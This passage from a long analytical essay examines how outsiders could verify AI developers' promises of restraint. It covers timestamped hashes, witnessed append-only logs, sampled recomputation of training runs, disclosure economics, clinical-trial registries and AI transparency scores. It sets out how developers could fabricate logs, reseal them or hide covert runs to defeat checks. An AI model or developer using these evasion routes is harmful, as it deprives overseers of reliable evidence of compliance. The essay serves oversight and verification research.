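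Neither organization shows that a commercial frontier lab would do the same. Marin has ten full-time employees, and a foundation set up by Nvidia head Jensen Huang and his wife, Lori, is paying for its computing. Nonprofits have no shareholders to answer to when a rival copies their methods. Companies may also lack the right to publish data they have bought. Feuer says other new labs buy closed datasets from brokers.

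### What publication costs

For a commercial lab, the most obvious drawback of radical transparency is losing its trade secrets. The AI Futures Project replies that if every lab published its algorithms, no lab could gain an advantage by discovering better ones, so the incentive to race for them would mostly disappear. Its example is research on AIs that reason in a form humans can't read. Many researchers would prefer to avoid this, but each company is tempted to work on it in case a rival does. If all research were public, each company would know whether any rival had started and would expect to share in whatever the rival found.

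This reply works only if everyone publishes. A single volunteer would give away its methods, learn nothing about its rivals' methods, and perhaps even speed its rivals up. OpenRSI, a project that measures how well AI agents can improve on human methods of building AI, already uses Marin's series of small training runs as one of its tasks. The agents start from the human recipe and try to improve on it. If a frontier lab paused its own training and published its research, it could give competitors a similar head start, and AI development overall might not slow at all.

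The risk of misuse comes mostly from publishing weights. After Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, some people argued that the world's digital infrastructure would not be ready in time for an open-weight equivalent. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* responds that similar fears about GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023 proved unfounded, and that restricting open models could weaken defenders. But those models were much weaker, so the false alarms are poor evidence about Mythos. *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* defends the value of open models to academics but takes the security concerns more seriously. It argues that safeguards on a closed model, though imperfect, make misuse harder, and that the developer can be held liable. Total research transparency avoids most of this problem by keeping the weights secret.

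It does less about covert projects, which could use published algorithms to train their own weights. *AI 2040* acknowledges this in a passage where researchers come close to an AI that can learn on the job from small amounts of data. It says that publishing such a method would be "a huge gift" to any covert project. The scenario's main defense is to restrict which algorithms anyone develops, so that there is less to leak.

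A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement found this inadequate because researchers might discover and publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, and controlling the big data centers would then no longer help. The commenter proposed making it a crime to spread advanced AI knowledge, much as the United States restricts what experts may reveal about radar and nuclear weapons. One of the plan's authors replied that limits on speech would probably make the public worse at judging AI risks. Another participant replied that secrecy might not stop the most capable cheaters. If American and Chinese officials worked in each other's labs, as the commenter suggested, both governments would know the secret algorithm, and either could run it covertly. This seems the stronger reply for an agreement between those two governments, but it doesn't address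 smaller groups that could use a published algorithm they would never have discovered themselves.

The amount of hardware a covert project would need is uncertain. The user backslashN objects that Plan A treats publication as safe because governments would monitor every cluster big enough to exploit the algorithms, whereas Anthropic's statement suggests that smaller clusters may already be enough. At about 4×10^14 useful operations per second each, roughly what an Nvidia H100 achieves in training, 30,000 chips could perform 10^26 FLOP in 97 days. Another user, Vladimir_Nesov, replied that Anthropic's claim covered most, but not all, of the models it released this year, and that the strongest ones may have used more. *Additional research for Plan A* reports that members of the plan's team had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain.

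Publication could also discourage useful safety research. A company that looks for misbehavior in its own models may find something embarrassing, and under total research transparency it could not hide the result. Plan A lists this among the downsides and warns of "safety theater," in which companies favor research that makes them look good. Filtered transparency would reduce the problem, because only auditors and other companies would see the results. Plan A's open access might also help, since outsiders could pay for experiments a company preferred to avoid. A developer that only publishes its own records offers no such access, and readers could not tell from its logs that it had avoided an experiment.

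### Which records are worth their cost

These costs differ greatly between kinds of record, so a developer that wants to demonstrate restraint has options between publishing everything and publishing nothing.

| Record | What it could show about restraint | Cost of publishing it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips and computing totals for each site | Whether the declared work stayed under a cap | Low: rivals learn the developer's capacity |
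| Training logs | When a run took place and how large it was | Moderate: rivals learn how efficient the developer's methods are |
| Code and model architecture | Whether a project used a forbidden method | High: rivals and covert projects can copy the methods |
| Training data | Whether the model had already seen the test questions | High: data is expensive, and some of it may be private or under license |
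| Weights | What the model can do, through direct testing | Very high: the capabilities become permanently available |

A developer that promised only to delay a run or stay under a cap could publish the first two kinds of record and keep the rest private. A promise to avoid some kind of research would require publishing more, because outsiders would have to read the code to see what an experiment was for. But the records that are easiest to publish are also the easiest to fake. Anyone can type a false computing total into a spreadsheet, while inventing a year of consistent code, logs and failed experiments would take a lot of work.

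## Dating records and showing they were not changed

Developers can fake records most easily when outsiders cannot tell when the records were written. An October schedule could confirm that Anthropic postponed its training run, but if the company published one today, outsiders would not know whether it was written in October or last week. Anthropic could have prevented this doubt by publishing a hash of the schedule in October, with almost no effort and without revealing its contents.

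### Hashes and timestamps

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters that serves as its fingerprint. SHA-256, a common hash function, always produces 64 characters. Even a tiny change to the file produces a completely different hash. For example, the hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to recover a file from its SHA-256 hash, or to find two files with the same hash. A developer that publishes a hash therefore commits itself to one exact version of a file without showing the file to anyone.

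A rival could work out the contents of a short file from its hash. If the file said only "pretraining starts November 16," the rival could hash that sentence with every date in the year and see which result matched. Developers prevent this by adding a salt, a long random number that they keep secret until they release the file.

A trusted timestamp adds a date to a hash. Suppose a developer finishes its training schedule on October 5 and sends the salted hash to a timestamping service. The service adds the time, 3:00 p.m., and digitally signs the two together. On January 20 the developer publishes the schedule, the salt and the signed timestamp. Anyone can then recompute the hash and confirm that this exact schedule existed by 3:00 p.m. on October 5. But the schedule may have been months old by then, and the engineers may never have meant to follow it. The developer could also have timestamped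 twelve schedules with different start dates and published only the one that suited it. Outsiders could detect this only if the developer had to register its hashes in a single public list, with one schedule per model.

A signed timestamp is reliable only if its signature can't be forged. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports an AI-found attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a recently designed signature scheme. The attack doesn't affect any production system. But anyone who broke a scheme used by timestamping services could forge timestamps with earlier dates, so it is safer to also keep copies of important hashes in several independent archives.

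To show that a file is recent, a developer can include something that nobody could have known earlier. The public randomness service drand, for example, publishes a new random number every few seconds. If a file contains the number from noon on January 18, and a service timestamped the file's hash at 1:00 p.m., the developer must have completed the file within that hour. But the developer may have written most of it long before, since anyone can paste a new number into an old log.

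The random number is more informative if the training run depends on it. A computer generates a fresh model's random starting weights from a number called a seed. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a way for a developer to commit to its seed in advance and prove it later. If the developer took the seed from a public random number published on January 12, the run could not have begun before then, because nobody could have known its starting weights. This would rule out continuing in January from weights saved in December, but the developer could still train a different model in December and use its output as training data for the January run.

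None of this makes the content true. A false computing total with a timestamp is just a securely dated falsehood.

### Append-only public logs

A developer that publishes thousands of records over a year could quietly drop an embarrassing one from its list. With an append-only log, the operator can add entries but cannot change or delete old ones without detection. The web already relies on such logs in a system called Certificate Transparency.

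When a browser connects to a bank's website, the site presents a certificate, a signed file confirming that the site belongs to the bank. Organizations called certificate authorities issue these files. In 2011 hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and used its keys to issue hundreds of false certificates. The attack prompted the creation of Certificate Transparency, a system in which authorities submit their certificates to public logs. Many browsers reject any certificate that lacks signed proof of submission to at least two logs. Website owners can watch the logs for certificates they never requested, so the system detects false certificates after authorities issue them but does not directly prevent them.

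Each log stores its entries in a Merkle tree. The operator hashes every entry, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats the pairing and hashing until a single hash, called the root, remains. Changing any entry changes the root. In a log with eight entries, A to H, the operator can prove that C is included by supplying three hashes: the hash of D, the combined hash of A and B, and the combined hash of E through H. Anyone can combine these with the hash of C and check whether the result equals the published root. Even for a log with a million entries, such an inclusion proof needs only 20 hashes.

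A consistency proof shows that a newer version of the log still contains all the old entries in the same order. If the log grew from four entries to eight, the operator supplies the combined hash of the new entries, E through H. Hashing this with the old root should produce the new root. According to the IETF internet standard *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, if a log has signed a timestamp for an entry and later fails to prove that it contains the entry, that is evidence of misbehavior.

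A dishonest operator could still keep two logs, showing one to a foreign government and the other to journalists. Each log could grow correctly and pass every proof check. The two logs' roots would never match again, which is why IETF's *Key Transparency Architecture* (2026) calls such a fork permanent and easily detectable, but someone has to compare the roots. Independent witnesses do this by signing a new root only after checking that it is consistent with the last one they signed. If there are 15 witnesses and readers require eight signatures, two conflicting logs would need 16 signatures, so at least one witness would have to sign both, which an honest witness would refuse to do.

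Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* describes a real network in which trusted custodians keep 15 such devices. One team, TrustFabric, operates the network, and Transparency.dev acknowledges that more independent operators would strengthen it. Under an international agreement, each government would presumably want to run its own witness. Witnesses don't judge whether the entries are true, so governments that distrust each other could share this job more easily than most kinds of inspection.

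An AI developer that logged its own training records would need witnesses even more than a certificate log does, because it would both write the entries and run the log. In Certificate Transparency, the authority that issues a certificate and the operator of the log have separate roles. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda explains that newer transparency logs drop this separation and compensate with stronger protection against conflicting versions of the log.

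The certificate system's record is mixed. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian certificate authority Fina issued 12 certificates for 1.1.1.1, an address that the internet company Cloudflare uses for a public service, without Cloudflare's permission. Fina said it was testing its own systems, and Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) reports no evidence that anyone misused the certificates. Outsiders found them in the public logs, but only in September 2025, more than 18 months after Fina issued the first one.

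Cloudflare should have noticed much sooner, since it runs a service that alerts customers to false certificates. But its system didn't raise alerts for certificates for numerical addresses, its filters couldn't handle the volume, and it had not turned on alerts for all its own domains. Its staff also mishandled two private reports before a public one reached the right team. Cloudflare called the detection "a lucky one," because most software that would use these certificates doesn't require them to be logged, so Fina could have left them out of the logs.

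A similar delay would make a log useless for checking a six-week pause in training. AI developers also lack certificate authorities' incentive to use logs, because a model trained off the record works as well as any other. Browsers often reject a certificate that has no proof of logging. In December 2025, an outside monitor found that 16 authorities had mishandled a change in the logging system, and that some or all major browsers were rejecting the resulting certificates (*Certificate Authorities Are Once Again Issuing Certificates That Don't Work*, 2025).

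### Tying a log to a real run

A log can preserve invented training records just as well as real ones. To find out whether a run took place as described, someone has to repeat part of the computation. Each training step uses one batch of data to adjust the weights slightly. A checker who has the batch, the code and the weights from before the step can repeat it and see whether the result matches the record.

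*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) describes a method in which the developer saves checkpoints during training and records the data used between them, signatures of that data, and settings such as the model's architecture. The checker re-runs some of the intervals between checkpoints, starting with those in which the weights changed most. Choi and colleagues (2023) introduced the broader idea of a proof of training data, which is any procedure that lets a developer convince a checker which data produced a model. One of their tests relies on models temporarily memorizing the examples they were just trained on. If a checkpoint shows no such memorization of the batch supposedly used just before it, the record is probably false.

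Later researchers found weaknesses in both proof-of-learning and the memory test. Some constructed proof-of-learning records that pass the check but take less computation than honest training. The memory test is better at confirming declared data than at finding data the developer left out. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, compared it with their own method and found that the memory test could not reliably detect undeclared additions.

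An honest re-run of training can end with slightly different weights, because computers round their results and chips split long sums in different ways. The order in which numbers are added therefore matters. On a machine that keeps three digits, 100 + 0.4 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If the machine adds 0.4 + 0.4 first, the total is 100.8, which it rounds to 101. A checker who tolerates small differences may therefore miss cheating, while one who requires an exact match will accuse honest developers unless they make their runs exactly repeatable.

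Recent work shows that developers can do this, but the burden depends on who will do the checking. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, reproduced 2,100 training steps bit for bit on models with 7 to 14 billion weights. Making the training repeatable and recording it slowed a 7-billion-weight model by 13 to 50 percent. However, the checker needs the same type of chip and software, so a Chinese laboratory with Huawei chips could not repeat an American run on Nvidia chips this way.

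Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, removed that restriction. Their company, Gensyn, trained a model with 1.6 billion weights for a month on 48 Nvidia chips. Anyone can repeat any step of the training exactly on Nvidia chips, Apple chips or ordinary processors. Gensyn published the data, a hash for every step and a checkpoint for every 100 steps, and it hopes that many volunteers will each check a few steps. The training cost about five times as much as with standard software, which few companies would volunteer to pay for a frontier run.

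Commercial developers have their own reason to make training repeatable, which may reduce this overhead. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, several of whom work at TikTok's owner, ByteDance, compare runs bit by bit in *OpGuard* to find bugs in production training. The overhead has already fallen for inference, which a complete log of a data center would also have to cover. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes how one group of engineers made a model's answers exactly repeatable with a slowdown of about 61.5 percent, which another group reduced to about 34 percent.

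Liu and Sharma tried to reduce the computation needed to produce the record itself. Their system writes a signed entry for every update to the model and repeats a random 1 percent of updates during training. It slowed training by at most 19 percent on models with up to 2 billion weights, and it detected nearly all data tampering large enough to meaningfully affect the model. But it relies on a scrambled program that runs on the developer's own machine, and they assume the developer cannot alter or imitate that program. That assumption may be reasonable for a scientific leaderboard, but a state that suspected another of cheating would be very unlikely to accept it.

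Recomputation is needed even when a developer publishes detailed logs, because fabricated logs can be hard to detect. For *SciCheck*, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) trained 2,700 small networks, some honestly and some not. In the fabricated runs, the trainer stopped early and filled the rest of the log with slightly altered copies of earlier statistics. None of the three anomaly-detection programs tested did much better than chance at telling fabricated logs from honest ones. A public dashboard of training statistics, like Marin's, is therefore weak evidence by itself. Marin's checkpoints, data and code are more valuable because they let outsiders repeat parts of the run.

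### How many checks are enough

Repeating a whole frontier training run is too expensive, but checking a random sample of its segments can still reveal false records. Suppose a fraction f of the segments in a log are false and a checker draws n segments at random. Each draw misses the false segments with probability 1 − f, and all n draws miss them with probability (1 − f)^n, so the chance of finding at least one is 1 − (1 − f)^n. If 1 percent of the segments are false, 300 checks have a 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 percent, chance of finding one.

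| Share of segments that are false | Chance that 300 checks find at least one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Almost 100% | 29 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 26% | 2,995 |

The number of checks needed to find a false segment depends on the share of segments that are false and hardly at all on the length of the log, so large violations are much easier to find than small ones. If a developer logged the work of 100,000 chips for a year and falsified 1 percent of the log, it would hide as much computing as 4,000 chips could do in three months. That would count as large-scale use under Baker and colleagues' definition, and 300 checks would probably expose it. But if only one segment in 100,000 were false, 300 checks would have a 0.3 percent chance of finding it.

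With 10 checks per run, the formula predicts that at most 35 percent of runs with a tenth of their segments fabricated will pass. When Nguyen and colleagues tested this, between 31 and 49 percent passed, depending on the type of network. At the high end, nearly all the passes occurred because the random draw included no fabricated segments. No run passed when the trainer had fabricated half of it. The complete system, which also screened the statistics, wrongly rejected up to 4.4 percent of honest runs, depending on the type of network.

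False alarms matter more as the number of checks grows. If an honest segment failed its check once in a thousand times because of rounding, 300 checks would produce at least one false alarm in 26 percent of honest logs. Governments would then have to argue about whether a mismatch was a violation or a rounding error. Exact matching is worth the extra effort partly because it avoids that argument.

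The formula also assumes that the developer can't predict which segments the checker will draw. ReplayAudit's design therefore makes the developer seal the whole log with a hash before the next public random number from drand is used to choose the segments. Xia and colleagues ran a test with a 7-billion-weight model in which the verifier used its own random numbers instead of drand's. They planted three falsehoods in a log of 100 steps, and ten steps were drawn at random. The verifier accepted the first seven it checked and rejected the eighth, where the log listed the size of the update as zero instead of about 0.085. The check took 145 seconds, compared with 363 seconds for the training.

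A developer could defeat this design if it were able to seal its log repeatedly. If a false log has a 5 percent chance of passing 300 checks, the developer could seal slightly different versions until the segments selected for checking revealed nothing false, which would take about 20 attempts on average. An append-only log with witnesses prevents this by making the first seal public and final.

Checking the most suspicious-looking segments first might save work, but it can also add work. Xia and colleagues ranked steps by unusual changes in the model's errors and weights. In one set of tests, the top 15 percent of the ranking contained nine of 15 steps with an altered training speed, but only one of 15 steps in which the trainer had skipped the update. In a separate timing test, using the ranking cut checking time by 49 or 67 percent for altered training speeds but raised it by 38 percent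 for skipped updates. These figures assume that the checker knows how many steps are false and how high they rank, which a real checker would not know. A clever cheater could also make its false steps look ordinary.

At frontier scale, rerunning even a small sample of a training run takes a lot of computing. If a developer divided a run the size of Grok 4's into 30,000 segments, rerunning 300 of them would require about 5×10^24 FLOP, nearly twice as much as Marin's entire current run. Shorter segments would take less computing but require more checkpoints. Even 30,000 checkpoints of a model with 500 billion weights would fill at least 30 petabytes.

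### What recomputation cannot settle

A sample can only come from work the developer logged. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all the data that enters or leaves a cluster of chips, but it excludes undeclared computing from its scope.

Even for logged work, a successful check doesn't show how much computing the developer used, as Xia and colleagues acknowledge. A developer might claim that a permitted job occupied 4,000 chips for three months when 400 were enough, and use the other 3,600 for a forbidden run. Every segment of the permitted job would pass the check. The checker might notice that the job should have taken far fewer chips, but the developer could blame inefficient software. Gensyn's run used only about 5 percent of its chips' theoretical capacity, because repeatable training is slow.

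To repeat a training step, the checker also needs the weights and the training data. *AI 2040* would keep the weights and some of the data in its opaque database, so members of the public could not repeat a step on their own computers, though they could confirm that a published log had not changed. They might be able to repeat some steps with computing time bought inside the data center, but they would then rely on the machines they were trying to check and on the auditors who oversee those machines.

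Another option is to let an outside party see the secret material. *OVIG* (2026) assigns a committee to repeat sampled intervals. Scher and Thiergart suggest sending the full training record to a data center that both sides trust, where inspectors could re-run parts of it. They also propose that individual chips save signed snapshots of the weights in their memory, which would connect the record to physical hardware. They estimate that this would take one to five years to develop. All these arrangements bring back outside checkers or monitoring devices, which voluntary transparency was supposed to make unnecessary.

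Zero-knowledge proofs might avoid this, because they let a developer prove a mathematical statement about secret data without revealing the data. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) distinguishes proofs that cover every training step from proofs that need less computing and establish a single property of the training or the result. Proofs of every step are still far too slow for frontier training. Liu and Sharma cite a system that needs up to a second per update for a model with 10 million weights, and a model with 500 billion is 50,000 times larger. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) takes the second approach and proves how well a secret model performs on chosen test material. A developer could use this to show that a particular model was below a capability limit, but not how much computing was used to train that model or whether the developer had a more capable one.

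Hashes, timestamps and logs require few resources, so any developer could adopt them now, while recomputation requires much more access. The table shows how much someone judging a promise of restraint could learn from each kind of evidence.

| Evidence | What it proves | What it suggests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hash with a trusted timestamp | This exact file existed by that time | The developer did not write it to fit later events | Whether the content is true, and whether the developer also timestamped other versions |
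| A public random number inside the file | The developer completed the file after the number appeared | The record is recent | When the developer wrote the rest of the file |
| An entry in an append-only log with independent witnesses | The entry has stayed the same since the witnesses signed the root | All readers see the same log | Whether the entry is true |
| A dated training log that nobody has recomputed | Only what its hash and timestamp prove | The run may have happened as described | Whether the developer copied or invented the statistics |
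| The same log after 300 random segments pass an exact check | Those 300 segments are correct | Probably less than 1% of the log is false | When and on which chips the work took place, and what else the developer was running |

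## Checking for missing records

Timestamps and recomputation test only the records a developer hands over, so it can pass all those tests and still mislead everyone by leaving out the one training run that broke its promise. Economists have studied a similar problem since about 1980, asking when a company will reveal bad news it could keep to itself.

### Reading silence as bad news

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom gave an optimistic answer in separate papers in 1981. Suppose a seller knows how good a product is and can either prove its quality or stay silent. *Essays on Disclosure* (Verrecchia, 2001) explains that a rational buyer takes silence to mean bad news and lowers the offer, until even a seller with bad news does better by revealing it, a process economists call unraveling.

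Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* illustrates the idea with students whose grade averages are spread evenly from 2.0 to 4.0. If only students with at least 3.8 reveal their grades, an employer will guess that a silent student has about 2.9, the average of everyone below 3.8. Students between 2.9 and 3.8 then gain by revealing their grades. Once they do, the average among silent students falls to 2.45, so those between 2.45 and 2.9 reveal theirs too. This continues until nobody above 2.0 has a reason to stay silent.

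Inspectors might be unnecessary if AI developers behaved like these students. Developers with the cleanest logs would publish first, and the others would then come under suspicion and publish too, until only the worst cheater stayed silent. This argument assumes that every disclosure is true, that disclosing has no drawbacks for the developer, and that everyone knows the developer has something to disclose.

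Recomputation helps with the first assumption, and skeptical readers can cope with statements that are true but vague. Verrecchia describes a model in which a manager who expects earnings of exactly $1 per share may say "at least $1" but may not lie, so investors assume the lowest figure consistent with the statement. By the same reasoning, outsiders should read Anthropic's delay of "at least six weeks" as six weeks. The other two assumptions are harder to defend.

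### When disclosure is costly

In 1983 Verrecchia showed that even a fixed cost of disclosure stops the unraveling. Let c be the cost and T the grade at which a student is indifferent between speaking and staying silent. At that grade, speaking is worth T − c, and silence is worth the average grade of everyone below T, which is (2 + T)/2 on Smith's scale. Setting the two equal gives T = 2 + 2c.

If disclosing a grade sets a student back the equivalent of 0.3 grade points, T is 2.6, and the bottom 30 percent of students stay silent. Employers correctly assume that silent students average 2.3, but a student with a 2.5 still prefers being treated as a 2.3 to revealing the grade and ending up with the equivalent of a 2.2. If the setback is a full grade point or more, nobody discloses.

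Verrecchia considers the loss of proprietary information arguably the most compelling cost of this kind. Smith cites studies which found that American companies frequently redact the contracts they must include in their filings with the securities regulator. An AI developer that withholds its code may likewise only be protecting a good algorithm. A developer that refuses to publish its chip counts and computing totals has a weaker excuse, and outsiders can reasonably treat the refusal as evidence against it.

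### When nobody knows whether a record exists

Some companies also withhold news that would be of no use to a competitor. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) offers an explanation. In Dye's model, some managers have no news and cannot prove it. Investors can't tell them apart from managers who are hiding bad news, which benefits the managers who are hiding it.

Suppose a fifth of Smith's students have not received any grades yet. Everyone with grades below about 2.62 will now stay silent, even though disclosure is free. The silent group consists of the students without grades, who would average 3.0 if they had them, and a slightly larger number who are hiding grades that average 2.31. Together they average about 2.62, so a student at that threshold does equally well by disclosing or staying silent.

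The innocent group is much larger when the question is whether a developer has a covert project. A developer that never ran a forbidden experiment has no record to publish, so its silence looks the same as that of a developer that hid one. Outsiders presumably believe that most developers never ran one. If 95 percent of the students had no grades, an employer would lower its estimate for a silent student only from 3.0 to 2.99. The absence of a published record of a secret training run is likewise almost no evidence either way about whether one took place.

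### How people respond to silence

Both models assume that outsiders draw the right conclusion from silence, given what they know. Jin, Luca and Martin tested this assumption in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), using a laboratory game in which a sender could reveal private information to a receiver or withhold it. Senders disclosed favorable information and withheld the rest when it was unfavorable. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to act, and their expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not skeptical enough about what senders had withheld, unless they got repeated feedback.

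A lot of bad news can stay hidden if employers are even modestly credulous. In the earlier case, every student has grades and disclosure is free. Suppose half of employers now treat a silent student as average, at 3.0, while the other half reason correctly. Students who don't know which kind of employer they will meet then gain by staying silent if their grades are below 2.67. This applies to a third of all students, compared with none when every employer is skeptical.

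Governments that suspect each other of cheating are probably more skeptical than the receivers in a simple laboratory game, but they would get little of the feedback that seemed to help those receivers. A government that wrongly assumes a gap in a rival's records is innocent may not find out for years, if ever. Journalists and voters, who would make up much of the audience for public records, have even less practice at interpreting gaps.

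### When a gap becomes a signal

Publishing by default is meant to make developers justify withholding a record, so that outsiders don't have to justify asking for it. If a developer has promised to publish every record or give a reason for withholding it, a record missing without a reason breaks the promise, whatever the record contained. But outsiders can object only if they know the record should exist.

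A simple way to reveal missing records is to number them. The scheduling software that developers use to assign jobs to chips could number each job in sequence. If a developer then published the records for jobs 1 to 5,000 except 3,112 and 3,113, anyone could ask about those two, whereas nobody would know they were missing if the records had no numbers. A timestamped log with outside witnesses would stop the developer from renumbering the jobs later, but not from running a job outside the scheduler.

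The developer could also publish an entry for each record it withholds, giving the date, the amount of computing used and the reason for withholding it. Outsiders would then know the record exists, which removes the problem in Dye's model. The problem in Verrecchia's would remain, because they couldn't tell whether "trade secret" was the true reason or an excuse. The amount of computing would help them decide how much to worry. If just two withheld jobs out of 5,000 used half of the developer's computing, the published records would be very weak evidence that it kept its promise.

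### Dated promises in medicine

Medical researchers have used dated public promises for decades. In a clinical trial, researchers give patients a treatment and measure outcomes, such as deaths within a year. If they measure 20 outcomes and publish only the best, a useless drug can look effective. To guard against this, researchers list their outcomes in a dated public register at the start, so that readers can later compare the list with the published results.

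The main American register, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000 and added summary results in 2008. For certain trials of drugs and medical devices, researchers must register within 21 days of enrolling the first patient and post results within 12 months of the primary completion date, according to *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities*. A three-week grace period does little harm in a trial that lasts years, but it would use up half of a six-week pause in AI training. The register held more than 500,000 studies by July 2024, but *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* notes that American law does not require most of them to register or report.

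Many researchers do not report trial results on time. *Misreporting of Patient-Relevant and Study Design Elements in Anesthesiology Randomized Controlled Trials* cites an earlier study in which 29.5 percent of trials had disclosed no results four years after completion, and many of the others had missed the one-year deadline. Weak enforcement may be part of the reason. According to *Assessing compliance to reporting mandates in glioblastoma-related clinical trials*, the American regulator gained the power to issue fines through a 2016 rule.

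Some researchers avoided the deadline for reporting results by leaving their finished trials marked "ongoing" in the register. Anthropic's 14-day wait has the same weakness, since Anthropic decides when training has ended.

The registers made it possible to measure how often researchers change their outcomes. A 2015 systematic review found 27 studies of the question. In the median study, 31 percent of trials had a discrepancy in a primary outcome, one of the results a trial is mainly designed to measure. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) then tried to correct misreported outcomes as trials were published. They checked every trial that five leading medical journals published between October 19 and November 30, 2015, against its earlier protocol or register entry. All five journals endorsed reporting guidelines that allow researchers to change an outcome as long as they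 say so and explain why.

| Finding in COMPare | Result |
|---|---|
| Trials with discrepancies that required a correction | 58 of 67 (87%) |
| Planned primary outcomes that the articles reported correctly | 76% |
| Planned secondary outcomes that the articles reported correctly | 55% |
| New outcomes that researchers added without saying so | 365, or 5.4 per trial |
| Share of new outcomes that researchers did declare as new | 13.7% |
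| Correction letters that the journals published | 23 of 58 (40%) |

Not all of these discrepancies amount to deception. Researchers may drop an outcome for a good reason and forget to mention it. Goldacre and colleagues did not judge motives. They added two outcomes to their own study after it began, and declared them. But readers of the articles would not have known that hundreds of outcomes had been added or dropped.

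The checkers know of only two mistakes among the 756 discrepancies they identified, both found because they had posted their working online. Checking each trial took one to seven hours, and software could probably do much of that work now. Getting anyone to act on the findings was harder. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter the checkers sent. *The Lancet* printed 80 percent of those it received, after an average of 150 days. Editors at one journal suggested that switching outcomes was acceptable if it didn't affect the main results.

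An AI developer could switch outcomes too. It might promise weekly computing totals for each data center and later publish one combined total, which would hide how much computing each site did. If the promise were dated, outsiders would notice the change at once. Experience in medicine suggests that noticing may not be enough when the people who receive the complaint would rather not deal with it. Medical researchers also have stronger reasons to register than AI developers do, since American law requires it for many trials, yet the results are still patchy.

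### What AI developers have disclosed so far

AI developers have made fewer dated promises, and most of what outsiders know about their openness comes from scorecards. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the third edition of an annual assessment, scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their main models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Companies disclosed least about their training data and training compute, and an outsider checking a limit on training would most need to know the compute.

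The fall in the average probably exaggerates the decline in transparency, because the index added companies it had not scored before, including DeepSeek and xAI. The researchers also updated the criteria for the first time, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline*. Still, Meta's own score dropped from 60 to 31, and adding other companies could not have caused that.

Differences between companies in the same year are better evidence about unraveling, because they don't depend on the change in criteria. Stanford University (2025) groups the 13 companies into three clusters, scoring around 75, 35 and 15. If outsiders treated silence as bad news and punished it, the companies at 15 would be under pressure to catch up with those at 75. Stanford HAI sees little sign of such pressure, and concludes that disclosure depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritize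 it.

Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists seven companies that submitted their own answers, including OpenAI, Google and Meta. The researchers had to compile reports on the other six, including Anthropic. Yet Anthropic received the highest overall grade in Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), partly for its relatively strong transparency. The two assessments measure different things, and a company can be fairly open about its safety policies while revealing little about its computing.

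Companies have also published promised documents late or not at all. Developers usually describe a new model's abilities and safety tests in a report called a system card or model card. Google and OpenAI told the Biden White House they would publish reports for all significant new public models. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* reports that in 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing its safety results, and that OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1.

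Some people defended Google by saying that the commitment did not require it to publish the report on the day of release. A due date would have settled whether the report was late. According to Transformer, it was unclear whether Google had done any safety testing, so outsiders could not tell whether the report was late or did not exist. They knew to ask for it because the model was on sale, but nobody outside a company expects a system card for a model it has not announced.

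An evaluator with private access can see gaps that the public cannot. For METR's 2026 report on loss of control, the *Frontier Risk Report*, the companies could redact their published answers, but METR's staff could compare these with the full versions. Even within METR, only one employee knew the details of its first exercise with an embedded tester, and for three weeks had to hide from a manager any hint of how it was going, according to Planned Obsolescence.

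When a company decides for itself what to redact, its disclosures are weak evidence that nothing alarming exists, though these redactions don't show that the companies concealed anything alarming. An evaluator who had seen the full text could strengthen that evidence by stating publicly whether any redaction affected the conclusions, but the public would then be relying on the evaluator's judgment instead of the records.

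Even Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which has relatively good marks, no longer thinks disclosure is enough. In June 2026, he argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency had been the right policy while the risks of AI were still unclear. Anthropic supported transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois, partly so that lawmakers could use what they learned to write more precise rules later. Amodei wrote that the risks have now arrived and it is "time to go beyond transparency" with binding rules. His proposal includes mandatory third-party testing of models above a compute threshold and government power to block any that present unacceptable risks.

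Amodei was writing about the safety of models, not about checking compliance with an international pause. The rules would also bind Anthropic's competitors, so the company has a commercial interest in them. But he described transparency as useful mainly as preparation for stronger measures, which is the least demanding role it could play in an agreement on restraint.

### A computing ledger

Missing records of computing are easier to detect than most other missing records because outsiders can calculate how much computing there should be. A given number of chips can do only so much work in a given time. If a developer publishes its number of chips and then accounts for their work, outsiders can see any shortfall even if they don't know what the missing jobs were.

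Take a developer with 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second. In practice chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose they achieve 40 percent of that speed. Six weeks contain 3,628,800 seconds. The chips therefore perform

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 3,628,800 ≈ 1.45 × 10^26 FLOP.

The invented ledger below divides this total among the developer's activities during a six-week pause in pretraining. In this simplified example, the chips work equally fast on every activity.

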